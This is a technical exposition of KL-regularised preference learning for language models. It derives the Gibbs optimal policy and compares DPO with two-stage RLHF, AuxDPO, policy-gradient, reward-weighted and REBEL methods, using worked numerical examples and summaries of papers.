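Language models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and all other responses have equal rewards. For the Gibbs policy to produce it half the time, its reward must exceed theirs by 20.7β. At β = 1, this gap corresponds to Bradley–Terry odds of a billion to one, but at β = 0.05 a gap of about 1 is enough.

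The proof also allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions, and π* may not be among them. The shortfall formula still applies, so the best policy the network can reach is the one with the smallest KL(π||π*). Suppose training can make A more or less likely but has to keep B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. The best policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.198, 0.481 and 0.321. Its value is 0.927, which is 0.100 less than the value of π*, and this gap equals its divergence from π*.

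### A uniform reference

Reinforcement learning researchers often add an entropy bonus, βH(π), to the expected reward so that a policy keeps trying different actions. This is the KL penalty with a uniform reference. With N possible responses and the uniform distribution u,

KL(π||u) = log N − H(π),

so penalising the divergence and rewarding the entropy differ only by the constant β log N. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes the same equivalence for control problems. The best policy is then the plain softmax of r/β.

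A KL penalty with any other reference is also an entropy bonus with a modified reward, because

E_π r − β KL(π||π_ref) = E_π [ r + β log π_ref ] + β H(π).

The modified reward favours responses that are likely under the reference policy. At β = 1 it is −0.69 for A, −0.20 for B and 0.39 for C, and a plain softmax of these values again gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

Tomihari and Sato study the case where the reward is log π_ref(y|x), so that each response is scored by the model's own probability of producing it. The Gibbs policy is then proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(1+1/β), which makes likely responses even more likely. In the running example with β = 1, this raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.66 but lowers the true expected reward from 0.70 to 0.45. This reward helps when the model's most likely responses also tend to be right. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems,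 sampling approximately from this distribution with β = 1/3 raised the accuracy of a Qwen base model from 41% to 71%, with no outside reward.

### Several references

A developer may want the new policy to stay close to several models at once, such as one that is good at code and another that is good at conversation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solves the problem with the penalty β Σ_i α_i KL(π||π_i), where the weights α_i are positive and sum to one. Expanding the logarithms gives

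Σ_i α_i KL(π||π_i) = KL(π||π_geo) − log F, where F = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^(α_i).

Here π_geo is the weighted geometric mean of the references, Π_i π_i(y)^(α_i), divided by F so that it sums to one. Since F does not depend on π, the problem reduces to the usual one with π_geo as the reference, and the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^(α_i) exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the second reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two references have equal weights. Then π_geo gives them probabilities of 0, 0.55 and 0.45, and the best policy at β = 1 gives them 0, 0.31 and 0.69. A geometric mean is zero wherever any of its terms is zero, so A has zero probability even though the original reference policy produces it half the time. Only responses that all the references can produce remain. An ordinary average would keep every response that at least one reference can produce, and the same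 paper shows that this average replaces π_ref when the penalty uses the swapped divergence.

Disagreement between the references also lowers the best value. In this example F is 0.70, which reduces the value by 0.35 at β = 1 for every policy.

### Applying rewards in stages

Multiplying by exp(r₁/β) and then by exp(r₂/β) is the same as multiplying once by exp((r₁ + r₂)/β). A Gibbs policy for one reward can therefore serve as the reference for a second reward, and the result is the optimal policy for the sum of the two. Wachi and colleagues use this to train a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. They prove that the order does not change the exact optimum, and note that the argument fails for penalties other than this KL divergence.

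Each time developers replace the reference with the latest policy and train again with the same reward, they weaken the penalty for leaving the original model. If they train to the optimum at β = 1, make the result the new reference and train again at β = 1, they get the probabilities 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, the same policy as training once at β = 0.5 with the original reference. In general, the values of 1/β from each round add up.

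*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. It gives a reward of 1 to the demonstrated token and 0 to every other token, and trains the model towards the resulting Gibbs distribution over next tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning is the limit as β falls to zero. It pushes all the probability onto the demonstrated token, which leaves the model little room to explore in later training. Using the Gibbs target instead raised average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, measured after reinforcement learning, from 55.1% to 59.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.1% to 39.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

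### The Gibbs policy one token at a time

A language model chooses tokens, so it matters what π* looks like at each step. For a partial response s, define

V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | s ],

where the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish the response. For a complete response V is the reward, and before the first token it is β log Z. The Gibbs policy chooses the next token a with probability

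π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(s,a) − V(s))/β).

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form, in which rewards can arrive at any step and the environment can respond at random.

Suppose A begins with "Sorry" and B and C both begin with "The". The reference policy gives each opening a probability of 0.5. After "The", it continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, so at β = 1 the value of that opening is log(0.6e + 0.4e²) = 1.52. The Gibbs policy begins with "The" 82% of the time, which is the combined probability it gives to B and C.

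The average reward after "The" is 1.4, which is lower than V because V reflects that the policy will favour C after writing "The". If we use the average instead of V at the first token and then choose between B and C by the Gibbs rule, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.198, 0.285 and 0.517, which are close but not equal to those of the Gibbs policy. Zhang proves that token-level updates based on the old policy's average rewards match the Gibbs policy over whole responses only in special cases.

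The shortfall can also be split by token. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, that a policy's shortfall is β times the sum of its KL divergences from π* at each step, averaged over the partial responses that the policy itself produces. Small divergences therefore add up, and an average of 0.001 at each of 500 tokens gives a shortfall of 0.5β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves a version with discounted rewards, and traces the result to work by Ofir Nachum and colleagues in 2017 and Jincheng Mei and colleagues in 2020.

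### History of the result

The mathematics is much older than language models. With h = r/β, the statement that the best value is β log Z becomes

log E_ref exp(h) = max over π of [ E_π h − KL(π||π_ref) ].

Probability theorists call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula. According to *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025), the version for finitely many outcomes appeared as an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback. Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan usually get credit for the general version, from the 1970s. In 1988, Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics, where it describes the Bayesian posterior. *Information from coincidences* (2026) states it as an exact equality that includes the shortfall term.

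Learning theorists use the formula to bound a predictor's error on new data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial, considers predictors drawn at random from a distribution. The bound on their average error is their average training error plus a KL penalty for moving away from a distribution fixed in advance, plus terms that do not depend on which distribution the predictors are drawn from. A Gibbs distribution gives the lowest bound, with training error in place of negative reward.

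The idea entered control theory in 2006, when Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* let a controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly. The controller minimises a cost for each state it visits plus the KL divergence from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves without control. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without the KL cost, the controller would jump to the state with the lowest cost. The main benefit was computational. The usual equations for an optimal value are nonlinear because they contain a maximum over actions. Here, in the notation above, exp(V(s)/β) is the average of exp(V(s,a)/β) over the next steps of the reference policy, so the exponentials satisfy linear equations.

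In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) used a KL divergence to control how far a robot's policy moves in one update. They wanted to stop policy search from losing information it had already gained and settling too early on a poor solution. Their method limits the divergence instead of penalising it, but the update has the same exponential form, with β as the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. The reference here is the behaviour that produced the latest data, so it changes from one update to the next.

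Ortega and Braun reached the same objective through the study of bounded rationality, which asks how an agent should decide when thinking takes effort. For example, an antelope that tried to compare every escape route would be eaten before it finished. They assume that the effort needed to move from one state of information to a more specific one depends only on p, the probability of the second state given the first. They also assume that effort adds up over successive moves and is greater for less probable ones. The effort must then be proportional to −log p, just as the work needed to push a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box is −kT log p. In their account, π_ref is what the agent would do without deliberating, β is the weight on the effort of deliberation, and the regularised value is a difference in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work.

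Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to language models in 2019. Neither they nor Ouyang and colleagues computed the Gibbs policy, because Z is a sum over too many responses. Both teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses and repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights. PPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, and Zhang notes that this biases the update. Several newer methods start from the exact Gibbs formula and then approximate it. For example, Zhang notes that the practical version of general preference optimisation sets the logarithm of the normalising constant to zero.

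## Recovering the reward from the policy

The Gibbs formula turns a reward into a policy, and it also works in reverse. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the running example at β = 1, the values of log(π*/π_ref) for A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding log Z = 1.027 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. It needs only the probabilities of one response under two models, so it is easy to compute. The second term needs a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

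r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. The log ratio for C exceeds the one for A by 2, so the policy alone predicts that C beats A with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, just as the rewards do.

The calculation requires the right β and reference policy. If we assumed β = 0.5 with the same π*, we would recover reward gaps half as large and predict that C beats A 73% of the time.

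### Rewards that give the same policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same comparison probabilities and the same Gibbs policy, because f(x) cancels in both. Conversely, two rewards that give the same Gibbs policy for the same β and π_ref are equivalent, because by the inverse formula each equals the policy's implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt.

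Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one implicit reward, the member for which Z(x) = 1. For the rewards 0, 1 and 2, the implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Replacing the reward with β log(π/π_ref) can therefore still represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows, as long as π can be any distribution.

Implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts, because they omit the term β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt. If two responses answer different prompts, the one with an implicit reward of 0.5 may have a lower true reward than the one with −0.5.

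With incomplete data, many more rewards become indistinguishable. If people compare only A with B, the labels fix the ratio of A's probability to B's in the policy but don't constrain C's probability. A policy that gives C 1% and a policy that gives it 99% can fit such labels equally well.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses the inverse formula to skip the separate reward model. In the reward model's loss, −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), DPO replaces the reward with the implicit reward of the policy π_θ that is in training. The constants cancel, which leaves the loss

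−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This is the same maximum likelihood problem, with the policy's weights as the unknowns. Training needs only the labelled pairs and the two models' probabilities for them, without sampling or reinforcement learning.

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

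A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) scales the step. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy equals the reference and all implicit rewards are zero. Once the implicit reward of C exceeds that of A by 2, a label preferring C has weight 0.12 and a label preferring A has weight 0.88. The gap then stops growing if 12 labels in 100 prefer A, as it would with a separate reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

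The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so a preferred response can become less likely in absolute terms, which is not always a fault. In the running example, B beats A 73% of the time, yet B's probability falls from 0.300 under the reference policy to 0.292 under the Gibbs policy because C gains more. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that one cannot tell from a comparison whether both responses were good, both were bad, or one was much better. They add an estimate of the quality gap to each comparison.

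The first experiments, by Rafailov and colleagues, used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. In a sentiment task with a known reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference. Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite academic, industrial and open-source studies in which two-stage methods that sample during training beat purely offline ones.

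### A preferred response can remain less likely

At β = 2, the Gibbs policy gives A a probability of 0.325 and B 0.322. People prefer B, but the policy still produces A slightly more often. The log-odds of B against A under the Gibbs policy equal the log-odds under the reference policy (−0.51) plus the reward gap divided by β (0.5). Whenever the reference log-odds favour the lower-reward response by more than the reward gap divided by β, the Gibbs policy favours that response too.

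*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that DPO and two-stage training have the same objective only if the Gibbs policy ranks the preferred response higher in every pair. Otherwise, it argues, DPO optimises for an advantage over the reference policy rather than agreement with people.

That conclusion does not follow from the algebra. The inverse formula holds for any positive β and any reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. With unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of every pair and an unrestricted policy, minimising the DPO loss at β = 2 gives exactly the Gibbs policy above, with A still more probable than B. The problem Yang and colleagues identify comes from the KL-penalised objective, which the two methods share. They accept that two-stage training can also leave the worse response more probable, but regard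 that as the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Their remedy adds constraints that favour the preferred response, so it targets a different policy from π*.

### Error bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

DPO and two-stage training can differ when data are limited or when the models cannot represent the right answer. Nika and colleagues published an early theoretical comparison in 2024. They assume a reward that is a weighted sum of d_R features, a log-linear policy with d_P features, and n comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They measure error as the highest possible expected reward minus the trained policy's expected reward, with no KL penalty in either. The table gives the order of each term in their bounds.

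| Method | Limited data | Regularisation | Extra term if the reward is not linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, then RL | √(d_R/n) | β KL(π_opt‖π_ref) | ε |
| DPO | d_P/(βn) | β KL(π_opt‖π_ref) | the smaller of ε and β KL(π_lin‖π*) |

Here π_opt is the policy with the highest expected reward, ε is the largest error of the best linear approximation to the reward, and π_lin is the best log-linear policy under the KL penalty. The hidden constants are large if some features barely vary across the comparisons.

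The regularisation term arises because both methods target the Gibbs policy rather than π_opt. In the running example π_opt always gives C, so at β = 1 the term is 1.61. The actual loss is only 0.65, since the Gibbs policy has an expected reward of 1.35 out of a possible 2.

Suppose there are 100 reward features, 100 policy features and 10,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, the data term is 0.1 for two-stage training. For DPO it is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1. Lowering β reduces the regularisation term but increases DPO's data term. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage training has the advantage when the reward needs far fewer features than the policy, or when data are scarce, and that DPO can do better with plenty of data and a fixed β.

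If the reward and the policy use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear in them, DPO solves the same logistic regression as the reward model, with β(θ − θ_ref) in place of the reward weights. Leaving aside any limits on the size of the weights, the two methods then return the same policy from the same comparisons, so the smaller bound applies to both, even though the two bounds have different powers of n. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also finds no difference in the amount of data needed in this setting.

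A reward that is not linear in the features adds a constant error to two-stage training that more data cannot remove. For DPO, Nika and colleagues argue that the extra error term shrinks if β falls in proportion to 1/√n, provided KL(π_lin||π*) stays bounded.

That condition can easily fail. By the shortfall formula, β KL(π_lin||π*) is the regularised value lost by restricting the policy class. For the restricted policy from the previous section, which must keep B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, the loss is 0.100 at β = 1 and 0.508 at β = 0.1. As β falls to zero, the loss approaches 0.6, because this policy's expected reward is at most 1.4, while the best response has reward 2. The divergence therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so lowering β does not remove the error.

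### When the policy class is too small

The derivation of DPO replaces the Gibbs policy with the policy being trained, so the policy class must contain the Gibbs policy. Viano and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and a real language model may not satisfy it.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the assumption fails. Even with unlimited data, the implicit rewards cannot then match every true preference probability. DPO chooses the policy that minimises

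Σ n(y,y′) KL(p_true(y,y′) || p_θ(y,y′)),

where n(y,y′) is the number of times people compared the pair, p_true is the true probability that y wins, and p_θ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. Each divergence is between two distributions over just two outcomes, a win for y or a win for y′. If the policy can match every pair, the counts do not matter. If it cannot, they determine which errors DPO accepts.

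The restricted policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θψ(y)), where the single feature ψ is 0 for A and 1 for B and C. At β = 1, the implicit rewards of B and C both exceed that of A by θ, although the true gaps are 1 and 2. Since the probabilities of B and C are always in the ratio 3 to 2, their average reward is 1.4, and θ = 1.4 maximises the regularised value.

If people compare only A with B, DPO matches the gap between their rewards and gives θ = 1. If they compare only A with C, it gives θ = 2. If they make both comparisons, σ(θ) equals the average of the two win probabilities, 0.73 and 0.88, weighted by the number of comparisons of each kind.

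| Comparisons | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A–B | 1.00 | 0.269, 0.439, 0.292 | 0.913 |
| Nine A–B for every A–C | 1.08 | 0.254, 0.448, 0.298 | 0.918 |
| Three A–B for every two A–C | 1.33 | 0.209, 0.475, 0.316 | 0.927 |
| Only A–C | 2.00 | 0.119, 0.528, 0.352 | 0.905 |
| Best policy in the class | 1.40 | 0.198, 0.481, 0.321 | 0.927 |

The first and fourth rows are an unfair comparison with two-stage training, because a reward model trained without C cannot learn C's reward either. The second row is fairer. Given enough comparisons in those proportions, a reward model with a separate score for each response recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and maximising the regularised value then gives θ = 1.4, whereas DPO gives 1.08 however much data it has. Comparisons of B with C would also help the reward model, but they have no effect on DPO here, because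 the policy's implicit rewards for B and C are always equal.

Two-stage training does better in this example because its reward model is more flexible. If the reward model had to give B and C the same score, it would learn a gap of 1.08 from the second mixture, and the policy would also end up at θ = 1.08. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that DPO and two-stage training give the same policy when the reward models and the policies represent the same set of rewards and that set contains the best fit to the data. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which pairs they cover.

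Shi and colleagues analyse the remaining cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent π*, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy can represent π* but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

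Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses, as online DPO does, does not necessarily help. In the running example, the restricted policy produces B and C in the ratio 3 to 2 throughout training, so online DPO trains on three A–B pairs for every two A–C pairs and gives θ = 1.33. The remaining error comes from averaging win probabilities instead of rewards, though here it lowers the regularised value by less than 0.001. Shi and colleagues prove that a gap can persist even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO's objective close to the regularised value.

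They tested the theory on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, two-stage training outperformed online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but used a weak reward model, online DPO outperformed two-stage training. Both results match the predictions, though the model is very small by current standards.

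### How far DPO can go wrong

In the running example, the wrong θ lowers the regularised value by at most 0.022, and every policy in the table is far better than the reference, whose value is 0.70. Gopalan and colleagues, however, construct a case in which DPO makes the policy worse than the reference.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third, the first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. At β = 10, θ approaches 0.1, the probability of the best response falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. Maximising the regularised value with the true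 reward gives a θ of about −0.05, which makes the best response more likely.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second responses, DPO also gives θ = −0.05. The result therefore depends on which pairs people compared, even though every label comes from the same reward and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often. Two-stage training with an accurate reward cannot lower expected reward in this way, because the reference policy is in the policy class and has zero KL penalty.

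The example proves that this failure is possible, but it has only one parameter and its comparisons are very unbalanced. A large model has many more ways to raise the probability of one response without lowering that of a better one.

### Adding auxiliary variables to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from a second kind of reward equivalence. Adding a constant to the rewards for each prompt is the only change that leaves the best policy the same when the policy is unrestricted, but many other changes do so when it is restricted. In the running example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1.4, 1.4) both lead to θ = 1.4. The policy cannot change the balance between B and C, so only their average reward matters.

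For a general policy, they approximate the regularised value near the reference policy, which is accurate when β is large. Two rewards then lead to the same policy if their difference δ satisfies

E[ δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0,

where the average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses, and the gradient is with respect to the model's weights. In other words, δ is a part of the reward that the policy cannot act on by small changes to its weights.

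AuxDPO adds δ(x,y_w) − δ(x,y_l) to the difference of implicit rewards inside the DPO loss. It trains the δ values along with the policy, subject to the condition above. The implicit reward no longer has to match the whole true reward, because δ can account for the part that the policy cannot represent.

In the running example, we set δ to zero for A. The A–B comparisons require θ + δ_B = 1, and the A–C comparisons require θ + δ_C = 2. The condition on δ becomes 0.3δ_B + 0.2δ_C = 0. The solution is δ_B = −0.4, δ_C = 0.6 and θ = 1.4, whatever the proportions of the two kinds of comparison. This value of θ gives the best policy in the class. Both kinds of comparison are still necessary, because if people compare only A with B, δ_C can take any value and the equations no longer determine θ.

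Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of possible responses, so AuxDPO keeps one δ for each response in the data. This weakens the link to the theory. A large model has far more weights than a dataset has responses, so the condition, when estimated from those responses, may have no solution except δ = 0, which reduces AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each batch and keep δ from shrinking to zero.

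AuxDPO was compared with DPO and two DPO variants on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with a better and a worse response to each, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The models were trained either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. Performance was measured by how often a model gave the better response a higher score. AuxDPO outperformed DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and it outperformed both variants in eleven.

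They also had Llama-3.1-8B generate answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives its accuracy.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

In further tests, they trained only some of the layers or a small set of added weights. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when few weights could change, as the theory predicts, but it also had an advantage when all of them could. The experiments did not include two-stage training, so they do not show whether AuxDPO gets close to the policy it is meant to recover.

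### Why a separate reward model can still help

Swamy and colleagues ask why two-stage training, which fits a reward model first and then uses it to train the policy, often does better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward model contains no information about preferences that is not already in the comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds none. Developers also often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so neither has an obvious advantage in flexibility.

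They trained Pythia models to summarise text and used the DPO loss to update the policy in both the online and offline runs, so that a difference between optimisers could not explain the results. They found evidence that several explanations, including better regularisation towards the reference policy, were not the whole story. The best-supported explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning the reward then takes fewer comparisons, and the second stage only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

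The token-by-token form of the Gibbs policy suggests why the policy is harder to learn than the reward. A reward model only has to score complete responses. To choose the next token well, the policy also has to reflect V, which averages over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. V can be complicated even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the policy needs all d. The squared error of the learned reward differences is of order (k log d)/n for a reward model and d/n for DPO. With k = 10, d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.007 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

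The smaller figure requires a search over sets of features. For a method fast enough to use, the guarantee is the square root of (k log d)/n, or 0.08, which is barely better than DPO's. The reward model's advantage also depends on a training method that looks for a reward with few features. In the paper's experiments on safety preferences, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model did learn the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

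Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare implicit rewards with separately trained reward models. Both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. They differ only in that the separate model computes its score with an added output layer, while the implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. The implicit reward generalises worse, especially to data unlike the training data, and the paper's theory and experiments indicate that this is because it relies more on superficial cues in individual tokens. An implicit reward is a sum of log ratios over tokens, so training raises it for a good answer by making that answer's tokens more likely. A reworded answer with the same meaning contains different tokens and may gain much less. A developer who needs to score new responses therefore has reason to train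 a separate reward model, even if a DPO-trained policy already provides an implicit one.

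## Fitting and sampling the Gibbs policy without its normalising constant

The Gibbs formula is exact, but a developer cannot evaluate it for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) would require a reward for each one.

Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so one could try to estimate it from a sample of reference responses, but how well this works depends on β. If the rewards of those responses follow a standard normal distribution, exp(r/β) has variance (e^(1/β²) − 1)Z². At β = 1, about 170 samples give a standard error of 10%. At β = 0.1, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. Almost all of Z then comes from responses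 with rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which no realistic sample contains.

Practical methods therefore avoid computing Z. Some train a policy with a loss in which Z drops out or has a known value. Others keep the model's weights fixed and sample from the reference policy in a way that favours high rewards.

### Policy gradients and reverse KL fitting

Raising a policy's regularised value means reducing its shortfall, β KL(π||π*), which researchers call reverse KL fitting. Z does not depend on the policy's weights θ, so it disappears from the gradient. Write

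R_θ(y) = r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))

for the adjusted reward of a response. The gradient of the regularised value is then

E_(y∼π_θ) [ (R_θ(y) − b) ∇ log π_θ(y) ],

where b can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. It changes the noise in the estimate but not its average, because ∇ log π_θ averages to zero under π_θ.

A training step samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and computes their probabilities under the policy and the reference. It then makes responses with above-average adjusted rewards more likely. At the Gibbs policy all adjusted rewards are equal, so no response is above average and there is no further improvement to make. PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are both methods of this type. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as b.

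The main weakness of policy gradients is that they average over the current policy's responses, so every update needs fresh samples. In large training runs, the machines that generate responses often hold a slightly older copy of the model. Weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one can correct for this, but that ratio is a product over tokens. If every token's probability has risen by 1%, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000, and a few responses dominate the update. The policy also learns nothing from a good response that it never produces.

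### Reward-weighted fine-tuning and forward KL fitting

Forward KL fitting reduces KL(π*||π_θ) instead. Expanding the logarithm gives

KL(π*||π_θ) = constant − (1/Z) E_(y∼π_ref) [ exp(r(y)/β) log π_θ(y) ].

This is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses, with each response weighted by exp(r/β). Suppose 100 reference responses consist of 50 copies of A, 30 of B and 20 of C. At β = 1, their shares of the total weight are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which are the probabilities the Gibbs policy assigns to them. Developers can generate and score the responses once and reuse them throughout training.

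For a single prompt, Z only scales the loss. But when many prompts share the same parameters θ, leaving out Z(x) gives extra influence to prompts on which the reference policy already earns high rewards. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to select training data, uses a version called BOLT that rescales the weights so that the 32 responses to each prompt have an average weight of one, which in effect estimates Z(x) from those responses. Rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 0.1, so a wrong answer has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a correct one. If two of the 32 are correct, each has a weight of about 16. At such a low β, the method is close to fine-tuning on the correct answers alone.

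If the policy can represent π*, forward and reverse KL fitting have the same optimum. Otherwise they can disagree. The restricted policy from the earlier sections must keep the probabilities of B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. Forward KL fitting gives A a probability of 0.179, the same as under the Gibbs policy, while reverse KL fitting gives it 0.198. The forward KL fit's regularised value is only 0.001 lower here. In general, forward KL fitting heavily penalises a policy for missing responses that π* produces. Reverse KL fitting heavily penalises it for producing responses that π* rarely gives, so reverse KL fitting is more likely to drop some good responses altogether.

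Reward-weighted fine-tuning fails when the sample contains too few good responses, and on a hard problem the sample may contain no correct answer. A common measure of how many responses contribute to the fit is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each response. For the 100 responses above, it is 57 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1, where only the copies of C have significant weight.

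*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) demonstrates this failure with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. With the model's thinking mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, every response received the same reward in 99.2% of the response groups. Turning thinking off and raising the limit to 2,048 tokens cut this to 60% and raised the total reward from 3 to 181. The starting model and training budget were the same in both cases.

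In another experiment, Fan compared how PPO, GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning changed the last two layers of the model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When the sampled responses came from a policy anchored to the reference, the similarity between PPO and GRPO was 1.000 in all three runs, while the similarity between GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning was between 0.11 and 0.20. Without the anchor, the similarity between PPO and GRPO fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Fan interprets PPO and GRPO as approximations to the same forward KL fit. That conflicts with the shortfall formula, in which the regularised value they optimise corresponds to a reverse KL. Their close agreement does not support Fan's interpretation, since two policy-gradient methods with the same rewards and samples should agree whichever divergence they reduce.

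Fan also compared final accuracy after training with equal budgets. Out of 256 problems, the original model solved 83, a model trained with GRPO solved 97, and one fine-tuned on answers solved 100. A model trained with reward-weighted context distillation solved 106. This method is a relative of reward-weighted fine-tuning designed for prompts that contain worked examples. The 95% interval for its advantage over the best standard method runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, so the experiment shows no clear difference. The experiment did not include plain reward-weighted fine-tuning.

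### Regression on reward differences

Because adjusted rewards are equal at the Gibbs policy, one can compare two responses and train the policy until theirs match, without knowing the common value, β log Z. REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises the squared difference

(R_θ(y) − R_θ(y′))².

REBEL fits the difference between the two implicit rewards to r(y) − r(y′). Z cancels, as it does in DPO, but REBEL uses the size of the reward gap, while DPO uses only which response won. A single comparison of A with C gives REBEL a target gap of 2, whereas DPO needs many labels to arrive at the same number.

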